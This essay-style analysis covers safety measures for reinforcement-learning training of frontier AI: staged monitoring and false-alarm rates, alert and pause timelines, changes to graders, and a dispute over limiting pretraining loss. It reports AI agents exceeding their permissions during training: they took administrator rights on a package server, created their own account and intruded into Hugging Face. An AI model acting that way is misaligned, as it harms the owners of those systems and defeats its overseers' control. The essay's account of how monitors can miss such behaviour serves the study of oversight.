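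No human team could read all these records. Just one of Xiaomi's training steps produces about three billion tokens, or roughly 2.25 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 150,000 hours, or 75 working years, to read them. So other models have to read the records, and they make mistakes. If 25 of 25 million episodes are serious and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless episode in a thousand, staff would get 25,000 false alarms along with the 25 real ones.

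OpenAI's answer is to monitor in stages. According to *Pacing model development*, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's commands and whatever reasoning is available. If a second stage also wrongly flagged one harmless episode in a thousand, and made its mistakes independently of the first, the 25,000 false alarms would fall to 25. The small detectors may also catch some of what a model doesn't write down. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. At Xiaomi, where producing episodes accounts for 43.8% of the cost of RL, that would add about 9% to the total.

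Before the summer, OpenAI had monitored less, and its accounts differ on how much. *Pacing model development* describes monitoring that focused particularly on frontier RL runs and internal deployments, while the technical report describes monitoring that focused on internal coding work rather than research. By both accounts, some tool-using training went without such monitoring.

A record is also useless until somebody acts on it. According to the technical report, agents first wrote a file to the package server on April 20, five weeks before a team noticed the message board. More logging would not have helped in June either, because the staff on call received an alert and let the evaluation continue.

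OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A pause within an hour would have been quick enough to prevent the intrusion into Hugging Face, which came about three days after the agents reached the internet. It would have been too slow on June 26, when the agents obtained administrator rights on the package server at 20:15 and had created their own administrator account by 20:28. OpenAI is working toward automatic shutdown for severe cases, which could reduce this delay. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would repair the model, but it wouldn't retrieve stolen data.

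### Safety tests and changes to RL

METR complained in 2025 that a test just before release can come too late. Company policies already partly addressed this problem. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), even in the middle of training. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools.

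Those intervals suited pretraining better than RL. If a developer counted only raw compute, RL would have to use three times as much as pretraining before the total grew fourfold. Adjusting for better methods could bring the test forward, but only if the developer already knew how much RL had improved the model. Three months is also long enough for 18 runs like the Qwen Team's, which made 1,000 updates in five days. Anthropic has since revised the policy several times, and version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a large section on risk reports, with provisions for outside reviewers.

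In August, OpenAI announced more specific changes for RL. In the technical report, it promises to set thresholds for intervening during a run. Staff would contain misbehavior immediately, correct it during training, or fix it before the next run, depending on its severity. OpenAI also plans to evaluate alignment in models it doesn't intend to release, including those it uses only to teach other models. A policy covering only models meant for release could have missed the research model behind most of the July damage.

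It is also changing what RL rewards. New graders assess how a model completed a task and give it credit for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Other environments teach agents to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents and to stay within their original permissions on long tasks.

Rewarding a model for stopping can teach it to give up on hard tasks. Suppose solving a task earns 1 point, failing earns 0, and stopping always earns 0.3. The model then scores higher on average by stopping on every task it would solve less than 30% of the time, including the hard tasks it might learn the most from. The grader should therefore reward stopping only when the task is broken. But OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended, so the grader will sometimes misjudge which tasks are broken.

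Instructions may also help. In a new test, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. This change is easy to make, but the result comes from preliminary experiments on one evaluation. In training, however, a reward for breaking the rules could gradually teach the model to ignore the prompt.

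The most expensive change was to delay training. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned frontier RL run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and check its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of research involving Astra or cybersecurity. Smaller runs are a sensible precaution, but they can miss the rarest behavior. If one episode in a million goes badly wrong, a run of 100,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of having none.

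### The dispute over limiting pretraining loss

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would instead postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and put more effort into alignment and the security of its weights. This also delays the RL that would follow. The two companies disagree about whether pretraining is the right stage for a shared limit.

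Pachocki had proposed such a limit eight days earlier. Developers would agree on levels of pretraining loss and other measurements, and not pass each level until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. OpenAI's best internal model had a pretraining loss of 0.732 in November. At the pace METR calculated for 2026, OpenAI would take about two and a half months to reach 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to begin.

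Mowshowitz quotes Cotra calling loss a natural metric for limits, and he supports publishing it, although he thinks it misses at least half the picture. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, and that Anthropic measures loss on different text. The first Claude model, from 2023, had a loss of 0.313 by Anthropic's measure, so a limit of 0.70 on each company's published figures would be absurd.

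A fairly simple solution to this problem is to test every model on the same text and add up the loss over the whole text. If one model cuts a passage into 25 tokens with a loss of 0.76 each, and another cuts it into 40 tokens with a loss of 0.475 each, both have a total loss of 19 and predict the passage equally well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could make a shared test set without much trouble.

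Kaplan's objections are harder to meet. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. Companies could also easily make their loss look worse, for example by changing how they end pretraining or by using a different training objective. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company could do this and recover the lost performance during RL. But to make a finished model look weaker, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

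Larsen and colleagues also worry about gaming. Their deliberately silly example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They would have auditors read the training code and data and try to draw out any ability the company had hidden. They think this would catch blatant cases, but admit it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has changed its training objective for other reasons.

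The objection most relevant to training safety is that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward RL. Kaplan expects developers to train smaller, cheaper base models much harder with RL. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and he warns that heavy optimization can turn a mistake in even one of them into misaligned behavior. A limit on pretraining alone would not restrict RL, the only one of the two stages in which the model can act.

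Larsen and colleagues accept much of this. They think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, and that a lasting slowdown would need other limits too. But they consider a loss limit incomplete rather than harmful, because it would still slow progress and developers could add restrictions on post-training once they had a shared standard. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. Continued RL would make the eventual jump somewhat smaller.

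The disagreement depends largely on how much extra RL a limit would cause and how dangerous that RL would be. Kaplan's four audit scores don't settle this, because they compare different base models after post-training, whereas a limit would lead developers to use more RL on the same base. OpenAI's finding that serious misbehavior increased during RL runs is more direct evidence for his concern. But a limit at 0.70 wouldn't force OpenAI to use a weaker base model than it already has. In the chess experiments, RL brought smaller gains to models with less pretraining, which suggests RL can't fully replace the pretraining that a limit would prevent. Kaplan's argument is strong against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal already included other measurements.

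Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who could test unreleased models. Anthropic also suggests a cooling-off period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for AI research. That period would begin only after training ends, so it would not address harm during RL. Embedded evaluators could help with that if the companies let them examine checkpoints and records during a run.

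Another option is to limit computing power across all the work that makes models more capable. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) offers a definition for such a rule, meant to include too much rather than too little. RL meant to teach new skills would presumably count, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by moving work from pretraining to RL. The limit would reduce the number of episodes a company could run, but the safety of each episode would still depend on the sandbox, the rewards and the people watching the alerts.
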